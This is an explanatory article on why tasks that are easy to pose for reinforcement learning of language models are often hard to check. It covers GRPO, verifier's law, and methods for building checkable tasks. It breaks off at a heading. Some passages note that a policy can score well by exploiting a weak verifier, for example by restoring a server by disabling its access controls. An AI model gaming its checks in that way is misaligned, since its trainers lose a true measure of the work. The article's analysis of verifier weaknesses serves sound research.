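# The generator–verifier asymmetry: why tasks that are easy to pose are often hard to check

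## Posing a task, solving it and checking the result

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and changing the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The tasks and some way of checking the attempts have to come from outside the model. The generator–verifier asymmetry is the difference between the effort needed to create a task and the effort needed to check an attempt at it. An engineer who breaks a server on purpose so that a model can practise repairing it has to build the fault with care, but a short script can then test every repair. By contrast, a user can request a personal health plan in one sentence, but judging the plan takes an expert or years of waiting for results.

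The mismatch became a practical concern when laboratories began to replace human judgement with automatic checks. In the older method, laboratories train a reward model, a second network that learns from human ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. In mathematics and programming, a program that tests the answer can replace the reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose coding problems came with test cases from the practice site LeetCode. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, trace the current wave of this training to OpenAI's o1, which trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since moved on to spreadsheets,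 expense reports and customer databases, and good tasks have become scarce.

### One round of training

A task consists of an instruction (the prompt), a starting state and a verifier, the procedure that scores the result. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the starting state is a software repository frozen when some of its tests fail, the prompt asks for a fix, and the verifier reruns the tests. The environment consists of the tools the model may use, the data it can reach, and the rules that determine what its actions change. A replica of a spreadsheet program can serve as the environment for hundreds of tasks. The field doesn't use these terms consistently. Barber and Denain count only the prompt and the grader as the task, while *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), from Microsoft, uses "world" to cover the environment, tasks and verifier together.

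Suppose the model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives the repository task and makes a group of attempts, say eight. Each attempt, or rollout, is a full record of files opened, edits made and commands run. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The verifier gives each rollout 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Suppose two of the eight pass.

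The next step depends on the algorithm. A common one is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the workhorse of this kind of training. It compares each rollout with its siblings. In the notation of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a group of $G$ rollouts with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$ gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

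If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If a fraction $p$ of the group passes, each pass has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The algorithm therefore gives rare successes a large weight, which is almost 8 for a single success among 64 attempts.

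The weights of the network then shift to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big],$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. A positive advantage rewards making the rollout more likely, and a negative one rewards making it less likely. The clipping removes any gain from moving the ratio further than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the favoured direction, and the last term penalizes drift from a fixed reference model. One advantage covers the entire rollout, so a pointless command in a passing attempt gains probability along with the edit that fixed the bug.

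If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and comparing them gives the policy no training signal. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the current model succeeds at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Whoever poses tasks has to keep them within a range of difficulty that shifts as the policy improves.

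A rollout's quality affects the weights only through its score. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only on rule-based rewards, developed poor language habits and mixed several languages in its text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes how DeepSeek addressed this by adding later stages of training on example answers and preference data.

### Two comparisons under one name

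In that round, someone poses the task, the policy solves it, and the verifier checks the solution. Writers on the asymmetry do not all compare the same two steps.

Jason Wei observes in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Huang, Li and colleagues cite Wei for the idea in their survey *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction* (2025), but define it more broadly, as a mismatch between the intelligence that a generator needs and the intelligence that a verifier needs. Their generator either "generates" tasks or "executes" them, so their definition covers comparing posing a task with checking the result, as well as comparing solving with checking.

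The claim that easily posed tasks are often hard to check compares posing with checking, so evidence about solving does not settle it. For example, a Sudoku takes long to solve and moments to check, but we can't infer from this how much work it takes to make one. The effort of solving also falls on the policy, and difficulty there is welcome up to a point because training is meant to overcome it. Posing takes the builder's effort once per task, while checking takes effort for every rollout, which in the example above means eight times per task in each round.

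*RLSR* (2025) uses "generator-verifier gap" in Wei's sense, but *ReSyn* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase for a third comparison, between solving a problem and building its verifier. A language model can make training data by writing out correct answers, which requires solving every problem, or by writing programs that check answers, which requires only knowing the rules. The policy trained against the model-written checkers improved faster on validation problems than one trained against the model-written answers.

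### A route through every city

Suppose the task is to find a route that visits each of 20 cities exactly once, on a map where roads join only some pairs of cities. Such a route is called a Hamiltonian path. Twenty cities can be ordered in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways. Clever methods skip most of these orders, but nobody has found one that stays fast on every map as the maps grow. Checking a proposed route requires confirming that each city appears once and that a road joins each of the 19 consecutive pairs. Doubling the number of cities roughly doubles that work. The problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

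The route problem is also easy to pose. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 training environments by hand, including one for the route problem. Each has a text template, a program that generates problems and a program that verifies answers. Their Sudoku generator blanks out cells in a complete valid grid, so it never has to solve a puzzle. The verifier checks the answer against the rules of Sudoku rather than the original grid, since a puzzle may have several solutions. A program can likewise lay down a route on a map first and add misleading roads around it, which guarantees that the map it poses has at least one route.

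The route problem is easy to pose, hard to solve and easy to check. It shows that tasks that are easy to pose are not always hard to check, though they often are. The work still took expert effort, because Zeng and colleagues had to write the generators and verifiers before they could produce problems in unlimited numbers.

Small changes to the question can make the answer harder to check. If the task is to find the *shortest* route, reading the answer through will confirm that it is a route but not that no shorter one exists. *NP-Engine* (2025), a training system built on problems of this family, rewards validity and quality separately. It uses rules to decide whether a solution is valid and scores its quality against the output of a heuristic solver, so the quality score is only as trustworthy as the solver. If the task is to decide whether a given map has any complete route at all, a "yes"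 can come with a route that proves it. For a "no", *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) notes that nobody knows whether a short proof always exists.

The gap between finding and checking also appears in trained neural networks. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small language model learned to tell valid round trips from invalid orderings with near-perfect accuracy on new maps, but could not produce a single valid trip.

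### Equal effort, and harder checks

Wei's other examples of easy checking are less clear-cut than Sudoku. One is BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers may lie hundreds of web pages deep, though a reader who already has a candidate answer can search directly to see whether it fits. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) likewise found that most such search tasks were easier to check than to solve, and that the difference grew with difficulty. Another example is a website on the scale of Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which, Wei says, any layperson can quickly confirm is working. This is true of what a layperson can see, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same tests while some have better engineering trade-offs, which a visitor can't see by clicking through the pages.

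Tasks in the middle of Wei's range take about as much work to check as to solve. Someone verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers has little choice but to add them again, and following another person's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between Sudoku, where checking takes exponentially less computation than solving, and matrix multiplication, where checking has no such advantage.

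The 900-digit sum is still a good training task, because a computer can add the numbers at once while the policy has to work without one. Zeng and colleagues rely on this difference, since their environments may run programs and the model may not. Solving and checking the sum take equal effort, in Wei's sense, when the solver and checker have the same tools, but in training they don't have to. The person running the training needs to know how much effort a check takes and how far to trust it, regardless of how much effort solving takes.

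Solutions at the far end take longer to check than to propose. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and Wei cites Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. His other example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose, but finding out whether it would benefit the general population would take years.

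| Example | Posing it | Solving it | Checking a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route through every city | A program plants a route and adds roads | A search that explodes as the map grows | One reading of the route |
| Sum of two 900-digit numbers | Two random numbers | Long addition | The same addition, or an instant by computer |
| Bug in a repository | Someone finds or builds a fault and tests that expose it | Reading, editing, trying again | One run of the tests |
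| Factual essay | A sentence | An essay's worth of writing | Often longer than the writing |
| Diet for good health | A sentence | A sentence | Years of observation |

Wei points out that work done beforehand can shift a task's place in this range by making it easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and with a thorough set of test cases, nobody has to read the submitted code. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones would settle many answers, but the checker would still have to look up the obscure ones. In each case, somebody does the checker's work in advance, as part of posing the task.

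### Verifier's law

From these examples Wei draws what he calls verifier's law. The ease of training AI to solve a task, he writes, is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
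3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The diet fails the second condition. It probably also fails the fourth, because people on a diet change other habits too. The repository task satisfies the first four conditions to the extent that its tests are thorough. It fails the fifth because two fixes that pass the same tests get the same score. Wei considers this failure mild because averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a graded number.

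Part of the law is a claim about the past, which evidence could bear on. Wei says that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and have so far been solved, and that virtually all the popular ones from the past ten years meet the first four conditions, but he gives no count. He also remarks that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the inference, because the record then contains few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the easy-to-check ones. Wei calls ease of training "proportional" to verifiability but proposes no scale for either. He explains the law by saying that networks learn most when they can take many steps with a strong signal in each. This causal hypothesis fits the mechanics of GRPO, where a noisy score yields a bad update and a constant score yields none. An experimenter could test it by degrading one condition at a time.

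Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and checkable, but he gives no date, so any failure could count as a task not yet solved. His narrower forecast, that any solvable problem meeting all five conditions will be solved "in the next few years", is easier to test. He also expects a jagged edge of ability, with AI much stronger on verifiable tasks than on others.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons, satisfies all five conditions. Wei notes that the aim in such cases is to solve a single valuable problem, and it does not matter whether anything learned carries over to others. He also writes that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to create an environment for reinforcement learning. That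 is nearly right for AlphaEvolve, but training a general language model also requires a supply of varied tasks at a suitable difficulty, a requirement that Huang and colleagues add.

### The survey's two axes

Huang and colleagues describe training as a loop in which the environment generates tasks, the agent executes them, and the environment gives feedback by evaluating the results. They then draw a plane with the intelligence required for generation on the horizontal axis and the intelligence required for verification on the vertical axis.

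Mathematics and programming tasks are hard to generate and easy to verify, which places them towards the lower right. It is difficult to keep producing good, non-trivial problems, but unit tests or a comparison with the known answer can check each result easily and objectively. A simple verifier can therefore train a model far more capable than itself, and Huang and colleagues observe that progress in reinforcement learning has come largely from this region. Creative writing, health care and policy-making go to the upper left. Open-ended tasks in these fields are easy to propose, but checking the results is subjective, requires expert judgement, or has to wait for slow consequences.

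Huang and colleagues place tasks on both axes by judgement, without measuring the intelligence required, and their horizontal axis has two meanings. For mathematics, it covers both making problems and solving them. For creative writing, it means only that the request is easy to propose, since writing a good novel is hard. The axis is most consistent if it stands for posing alone. Even then, its two ends represent slightly different things. A mathematics problem ready for training includes its answer, whereas "write a health plan for this patient" is still only a prompt, and the hard part is attaching a verifier to it.

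Tasks within a single domain can also belong in different places. A programming task with unit tests belongs at the lower right, but judging which of two working designs will be easier to maintain belongs much higher. The planted route and the 900-digit sum belong at the lower left, because posing and checking them both take almost no effort once the programs exist.

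## Why tasks that are easy to pose tend to be hard to check

A request for a health plan takes only a sentence because it doesn't specify what would make one plan better than another. Whoever checks the plans has to work that out, which explains much of why tasks that are easy to pose tend to be hard to check. Some of the difficulty comes from the subject itself and remains however carefully the prompt is worded. The pattern may also partly reflect which tasks people bother to build.

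### The standard that the prompt leaves out

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026) contrasts repairing a broken server with explaining what went wrong. To create the repair task, a builder starts with a healthy web server in a Linux container and a health check that confirms it responds. The builder then introduces a fault, such as a bad configuration line or a wrong file permission, and confirms that the server now fails. The health check becomes the verifier. The task "explain this outage" takes only one line to write, but it comes with no test.

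Whoever grades the explanation has to settle questions that the prompt's author skipped. Naming the bad configuration line might be enough, or a good answer might also have to explain how the line got there and why no alarm went off. An engineer on call needs a different explanation from a customer who lost an afternoon's orders. The repair task leaves some questions open too, since a policy could get the server running by switching off its access controls. But the builder settled the main question, what counts as a working server, by choosing the health check.

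If a prompt is easy to write because it lacks a standard for checking the answer, adding that standard should make the task harder to pose and easier to check. For example, a builder could plant the fault as before but ask for an explanation instead of a repair. Because the builder knows the cause, a script can check the explanation's central claim by testing whether the policy named the right line in the right file, although the rest of the explanation still needs a reader. Posing this task takes about as much work as posing the repair. Conversely, deleting the tests from a repository task and replacing the bug report with "improve this code" makes the task easier to pose and harder to check.

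Another of Zhang's examples combines a part that is easy to check with one that is hard to check. A customer wants to return an item, and the policy must follow a written returns procedure, look up the order, issue the refund and tell the customer what they need to know. The builder had to create the order in a database, so a program can compare the final database with the expected one. The messages to the customer have no such reference, and Zhang notes that they are hard to check deterministically.

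Stating precisely what counts as a correct answer can be harder than producing one. *VERINA* is a benchmark of 189 hand-picked programming tasks in Lean, a language in which programmers can state what their code must do and a computer can check proofs that it does. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, wrote correct code 72.6 per cent of the time but sound and complete specifications only 52.3 per cent of the time. Such a specification accepts every correct program and rejects every wrong one. Newer models may have closed this gap.

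A test suite also depends on someone's judgement about what matters. Two programmers testing the same booking page for a clinic would probably write different tests. One might look for double bookings, while the other checks that a blind patient can use the calendar. A computer can run either suite, but a person has to decide whether passing it means the page does what the clinic wanted. A person has to make the same decision about a formal proof, because it establishes only the statement someone chose to prove.

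### Problems that need an answer key

In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with its tests included, from problems that a checker can mark only with privileged information. Kim's example of the second kind is short-answer competition mathematics, such as the American contest AIME, where no program can mark an answer without the official one.

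Kim uses "privileged information" to mean information that nobody knows how to produce from the problem and the proposed solution alone. Kim contrasts it with auxiliary information, which a solver or another model can add, such as written reasoning, a critique, or tests that a model infers from the instructions. In principle, auxiliary information adds nothing about correctness, because the problem and the solution already determine whether the solution is right, but it can save the checker a lot of computation.

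This distinction helps show when the poser has to do the solver's work. A Sudoku generator can skip solving the puzzle, but someone who sets a new competition problem usually has to solve it, or pay someone who can, before training starts. Kim argues that without an answer key, checking a bare final answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the checker has to reconstruct the derivation. Mathematics questions without answers are therefore easy to pose for the same reason that "explain this outage" is.

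Written reasoning makes checking easier, and *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence of how much. Three models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. Human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. All three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would be right exactly as often as its steps were right, so the result shows only that each model flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones.

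### Checks that stay expensive

An answer can be hard to check even when the prompt includes all the necessary context. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally distinguishes two kinds of task. In the first, the right answer depends on missing context, and a checker who receives that context can verify the answer quickly. In the second, people disagree even when they have the context. The paper proves that no deterministic verifier (one that always gives the same verdict on the same answer) can be perfectly accurate on tasks of the second kind.

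It is easy to ask for a good poem but hard to check the result, because qualified readers disagree about what is good. If 70 of 100 such readers would accept a poem and 30 would reject it, any fixed verdict agrees with at most 70 of them. A longer prompt helps only if it replaces "good" with a criterion the readers agree on, such as a rhyme scheme, but a policy trained on that criterion learns to rhyme, not necessarily to write good poems.

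For other tasks, qualified judges might well agree, but there are too few of them. Martin Monperrus points out that AI can now generate a full scientific paper in minutes, while each submission takes hours of reviewers' time. Training multiplies the time experts must spend. If 1,000 prompts each receive eight attempts and an expert needs an hour to check each attempt, checking one pass through the prompts takes 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

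*UQ* (2025) builds a benchmark from questions that nobody has answered. These questions provide a ready supply of hard prompts, but even experts have no answer key for them, so answers can't be marked automatically as they are in exam-style benchmarks. *UQ* instead uses "validators", which are meant to rule out false answers without proving that any answer is correct. It acknowledges that these validators are often wrong and presents them as an aid to human reviewers. Measuring their accuracy also requires known answers, so *UQ* tested them on Humanity's Last Exam, a different set of hard questions that has an answer key.

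Some consequences arrive too late for experts to observe when grading. A panel of doctors can approve a health plan that turns out, five years later, to have done harm. The delay also makes training impractically slow, because each update requires scores for fresh attempts from the current policy. If every score took a year to arrive, 100 successive updates would take a century. Running more trials in parallel would make each update more reliable but would not shorten the wait between updates. A trainer could use an early sign, such as blood pressure after eight weeks, but would then need evidence that it predicts the outcome that matters.

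### Properties that must hold for every input

Tests are a quick and agreed way to check software, but *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* points out that a test suite covers only a finite number of inputs and outputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible inputs. Whoever requests the function usually wants it to work on all of them, but a million successful tests leave almost all of them untried.

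The LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that people overestimate how easy checking is because they think of problems in NP, such as the route through every city, whose solutions are easy to verify. The slogan that verification is easier than generation therefore holds for problems chosen for easy verification, which the post calls a less impressive claim.

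The counterexample concerns programs that halt, or eventually stop. "Generation" here means producing a program that halts, which is trivial because a program can just print a word and stop. "Verification" means taking a program and confirming that it halts. As Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* recounts, Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether a program halts. In the usual argument, one assumes that such a procedure exists and builds a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of the result, looping forever if the result is "halts" and halting if it is "loops".

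The result extends well beyond halting. The newsletter Computer Things explains that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure that works for every program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. The newsletter adds that a check may still be possible for a specific class of programs and inputs.

Several readers of the LessWrong post objected that it compares one program the author chose with every program that anyone might submit. The program that prints a word is easy to verify too. The objection is correct, but the same imbalance exists in training, where the policy needs only one acceptable answer and the verifier has to judge whatever the policy submits. Kim makes a similar point in general terms. Adding a search over candidates turns a verifier into a solver, but no universal method turns a solver into a verifier, because a solver may produce some of the correct answers and never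 the others.

One commenter suggested that someone who asks for a program that halts, and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, can refuse it and ask for something clearer. The post's author replied that the difficulty arises when there is an adversary, possibly an implicit one, who will look for a submission that seems clear and isn't. The commenter accepted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to watch the whole program, but argued that a security flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so an AI system that finds flaws could help people check code. Another participant answered that confirming individual flaws never establishes that none are left.

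Reinforcement learning creates an adversary of this kind even if the policy does not intend to deceive, because it makes any rollout that scores well more likely, including one that scores well by mistake. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) therefore requires a verifier to be sound, efficient, and robust when a generator (whatever produces the answers) trains against it. It claims that only formally grounded domains, such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games, have such verifiers today, and that human raters, reward models and language-model judges all fail under enough optimisation. Including program execution seems generous, because running a program reliably shows only what it does on the inputs tried, and most people want to know more than that.

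A trainer can still follow the commenter's advice and give zero to anything the verifier can't settle. But this wrongly rejects correct programs that are hard to follow, and it doesn't stop a wrong program that looks simple. The trainer could also restrict what the solver may submit. A participant in the same discussion mentioned that most websites don't let users enter raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless, so they accept a simpler notation instead. Several participants also suggested requiring a proof along with the program, since a computer can check a proof mechanically. This shifts the difficulty to the solver, and on *VERINA*, o3 managed only 4.9 per cent of the proofs.

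### Cheap on both counts, and expensive on both

Some tasks are easy both to pose and to check, so the trade-off is not strict. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes a particularly clear example, in which someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks for the primes back. Once the primes are chosen, posing the problem takes one multiplication. Checking an answer takes a split second, but solving the problem is practically impossible.

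The problem is useless for training, though, because no attempt ever succeeds and a wrong answer contains no hint of how close it came. Smaller primes would give the policy something to learn, but only until it answered every question correctly. Zhang puts this in a formula. If the policy solves a pass-or-fail task with probability $p$, the variance of its score is

$$p(1-p),$$

which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. A task that the policy solves 98 per cent of the time has the same variance as one that it solves 2 per cent of the time, about 0.02.

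The pass rate on sums and Sudoku puzzles approaches 100 per cent once a policy has mastered them. Zeng and colleagues delay this by giving each of their environments an adjustable difficulty level, which in the sorting environment sets the length of the list. Scores then stay mixed for longer, although sorting 200 numbers may teach little that sorting 100 did not. Barber and Denain report that developers may discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent. The variance of the scores is then 0.21, close to its maximum of 0.25, so a vanishing signal can't be the whole reason for discarding the task. Developers may have harder tasks on which the same computing power would do more good.

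Some tasks in laboratory science are hard both to pose and to check. Suppose the task is to find out why a line of cells has stopped producing a protein. The poser needs the cells, or detailed records of them, and some reason to believe that the answer can be found. The checker may need weeks of experiments to test each proposed explanation, and more weeks to repeat the experiments that seem to work.

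These cases suggest that selection could create the appearance of a trade-off. None of the sources makes this argument about posing and checking, so it is analysis. Suppose there are 400 possible tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard to pose and easy or hard to check, so that the difficulty of posing a task is unrelated to the difficulty of checking it. Builders drop 80 of the tasks that are easy both to pose and to check because the policy has mastered them. They never build 80 of the tasks that are hard both to pose and to check because they are too expensive.

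| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to pose** | 20 of 100 remain | 100 of 100 remain |
| **Hard to pose** | 100 of 100 remain | 20 of 100 remain |

Half of all the easily posed tasks were hard to check, but among those that remain, 100 of 120 are, or 83 per cent. The remaining tasks show a strong trade-off between ease of posing and ease of checking, although the two were unrelated in the original set. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox.

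The LessWrong post suggests that people prefer to work on problems whose solutions are easy to verify, because such problems are easier to understand, outsource and profit from. If so, this selection makes checking look easier in everyday experience than it is across all problems.

Selection can't explain everything about how hard tasks are to pose and check, however. In the outage example, planting a known fault made the task harder to pose and the explanation easier to check, even though the tasks being compared stayed the same. Disagreement among readers, scarce experts, late results and unlimited inputs also make checking hard, regardless of what anyone decides to build. But these causes don't make a task easy to pose, as the laboratory case shows.

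For a given task, leaving out the standard for judging the work saves effort at the start, but someone has to make up for it when grading, unless the rules of the problem already supply a check. This is a narrower claim than the slogan that tasks that are easy to pose are hard to check. Selection could explain much of the wider pattern, in which whole fields sit in opposite corners of the diagram by Huang and colleagues. Measuring how much would require a sample of tasks drawn before builders discarded any, with the effort of posing and checking recorded for each.

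### Are mathematics tasks easy to make?

Mathematics is the standard example of a field where tasks are easy to check, but the sources disagree about how hard those tasks are to produce. Huang and colleagues consider good ones hard to generate. Barber and Denain report that they are relatively easy to produce, because they need verifiable answers but no elaborate environment. The founder of a company that builds environments told them the same, and added that what models learn from these tasks doesn't transfer as well to other abilities.

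One of the two accounts may be about valid tasks and the other about tasks a model can still learn from. A valid mathematics task needs a clear question and a correct answer key. For a model to learn from the task, the current policy must also sometimes solve it and sometimes fail. Anyone can produce millions of valid tasks by adding random numbers, but a capable model will learn nothing from most of them.

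*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes VHG, a system that generates problems in indefinite integration, where a computer can check a proposed answer by differentiating it. VHG verifies each problem together with its reference answer and separately records how often a solver model succeeds, so it can keep a valid problem even if every sampled attempt was wrong. Over three rounds, such valid but unsolved problems made up 4.6, 7.0 and then 8.7 per cent of all candidates, so even with a mechanical check, more than nine in ten candidates were either invalid or solved at least once.

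This supports the distinction between valid and difficult tasks, but a solver can't yet learn from problems it never solves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would still include some of these problems, because they can become learnable after further training. Difficulty may also be a poor guide to usefulness. Zhang cites a result from SWE-smith, which makes programming tasks by inserting bugs into working code. A task's difficulty rating predicted whether a model could solve it, but not how much the task helped training.

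Most of the conflict is resolved by distinguishing valid tasks from tasks the policy can still learn from, since developers can find valid tasks easy to make while Huang and colleagues find the other kind hard. This distinction doesn't address the founder's complaint about transfer. A task can be valid and give a strong training signal, yet improve the policy at little besides mathematics. A developer who wants broader abilities would have reason to buy fewer such tasks, however easy they were to make.

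In research mathematics, even a valid task may have no easy check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which draws on the many questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, observes that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement, and a checker can't test such a statement by examining one object. Two earlier benchmarks, HorizonMath (101 problems) and FM:OP (50 problems), avoided this difficulty by choosing problems whose solution is an object that a program can test.

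That choice means somebody has to write the checking code by hand, and HorizonMath also needs a language model to reject answers that rely on hard-coded constants or numerical root-finding. If the object doesn't exist, the task has no solution, and the checker can't show this because it can only check the objects it is given.

*FrontierMath Erdős* instead states each conjecture in Lean and counts a problem as solved only when a checking program accepts the submission. This lets a program check general proofs, but it adds a step to posing the task. Someone has to translate Erdős's question into Lean exactly, or the checker may accept a correct proof of a different statement.

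## How checkable tasks are produced in bulk

A person can write a single task and its check by hand, but a training run may need thousands of tasks. Builders therefore look for procedures that produce each task together with its check. Most builders start with an answer, a working program or a finished database that they already trust, and derive the task from it.

### Starting from the answer

Differentiating a function is mechanical, while integrating one can take ingenuity. In one of the environments that Zeng and colleagues built, a program therefore picks a function, differentiates it, and gives the policy only the derivative. If the program picks $x^2\sin x$, the policy gets $2x\sin x + x^2\cos x$ and has to find a function with that derivative. The program can check the answer without integrating, by comparing it with the original function and allowing for an added constant and other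 ways of writing the same expression. Longer starting functions make the problems harder.

*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) also builds systems of equations from their solutions. For example, if the program starts from $x = 3$ and $y = -1$, it can multiply and add these equations to get $2x + 5y = 1$ and $3x - y = 10$, which hide the solution without changing it. The program can then delete an equation, so that many solutions fit, or add a contradictory one such as $2x + 5y = 7$, so that none does. Deleting an equation doesn't always leave a question without a single answer, because the question may concern only one unknown, which the remaining equations may still determine. *Reasoning Core* uses outside programs, including symbolic algebra systems, to verify solutions.

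Working backwards also limits which problems the policy is trained on. Integrals made by differentiating ordinary functions always have an answer in terms of ordinary functions. Many others, such as the integral of $e^{-x^2}$, have no such answer, and a policy trained only on reversed derivatives gets no practice recognizing them.

When nobody can run a problem backwards, a program may still be able to solve it. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from programming-contest problems that already have correct solutions. For each problem, a language model writes a generator of random inputs, the existing solutions compute the outputs, and the policy has to work out the output without running any code. Xu and colleagues keep only problems with a single correct output, and confirm that several independent solutions agree on the generated inputs and that the outputs vary enough. They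 made 2,739 environments from 4,973 problems.

One of the printed examples is probably easier than it looks. The contest problem gives a sequence of numbers, lets the solver reverse the signs of a stretch at the beginning and another at the end, and asks for the largest possible total. The generator draws only positive numbers, so the best choice is to reverse nothing, and the answer is the sum of the sequence. The existing solutions would agree on every input and the totals would vary, so the task would pass both checks, even though a solver would learn little from it besides addition. The printed code may be simplified, because it would crash at the highest difficulty levels, which need more distinct numbers than the 99 available.

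### Breaking something that works

Zhang's broken-server task starts from a healthy machine. Software repositories allow the same approach on a much larger scale, because their developers have already written tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, collects bugs that developers reported and fixed on the code-sharing site GitHub, so its supply of tasks grows only as fast as people make and fix bugs. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes a way to introduce bugs on purpose. A program sets up a repository in a container and alters the code until some of its tests fail. A language model turns the failed tests' output into a bug report. The policy receives the report and the broken code, and the same tests score its repair.

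On Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites, this method yielded 267 tasks, compared with 11 in SWE-bench. The builder doesn't have to write any tests, but the policy may be able to read the existing ones, and *SWE-smith* describes the tasks as unsuitable for evaluation because they have no hidden tests. A bug that no test detects never becomes a task, so the method also misses the kinds of bugs that the test writers overlooked.

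Breaking code in an instructive way is harder than simply breaking it. *SWE-Hub* (2026) points out that trivial changes, such as flipping a comparison or replacing $a + b$ with $a$, meet every condition for a valid task but teach little. Edits to a single function also tend to cause failures close to the faulty line, whereas in large systems a symptom may appear several layers away from its cause.

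Other builders have tried to produce bugs the way programmers do. *BugPilot* (2025) uses a coding agent, run by Claude Sonnet 4, to add new features to a repository, and keeps the attempts that accidentally break an existing test. These bugs were harder for three models than the ones from SWE-smith or those the agent introduced on instruction. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains models on reversed versions of real bug fixes so that they can produce similar bugs elsewhere. When bugs were compared for how likely they were to occur in real development, two versions of the system won 55.9 and 61.2 per cent of the time, a modest gain in realism if an even split is the baseline. All these systems still use the repository's own tests for checking, so making bugs more realistic requires no extra work on the verifier.

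### Fixing the end state or hiding the source

Office tasks usually change records, so a builder can define success by what the records should look like afterwards. For the refund in Zhang's example, the builder can produce the expected database by carrying out the correct refund on a copy. The policy may look up the order and the returns procedure in any sequence, but if it mistakenly issues a second refund, its records won't match the expected database.

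The same record can also supply the answer to a question. In a cloud-computing task from *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), one file describes four databases that keep their backups for 14, 14, 21 and 7 days. A program uses the file to build a working simulation of the cloud service and, separately, to compute the answer. The policy has to find the company's minimum of 7 days, report an average of 14, and conclude that nothing is wrong. A label on one database gives 30 days as its target, so a policy that uses that figure gets the average wrong.

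A builder can start from a document instead. *ReSyn* mentions an earlier system that gives a language model retrieved passages and has it write questions with answers. If the builder then withholds the passage, the policy has to find or recall a fact that the first model copied from it. Marking is easy only if the question has one correct answer. A question about a bridge that opened in 1932 may fit one bridge in the passage and several others elsewhere, and the first model can't tell from the passage alone whether those others exist.

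In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) train models to use a terminal, a text interface for controlling a computer. For each task, a language model writes an instruction and private notes that list the exact file contents, locations and results to expect. The starting files and tests are based on these notes, which the model being trained never sees.

### Planning the solution first

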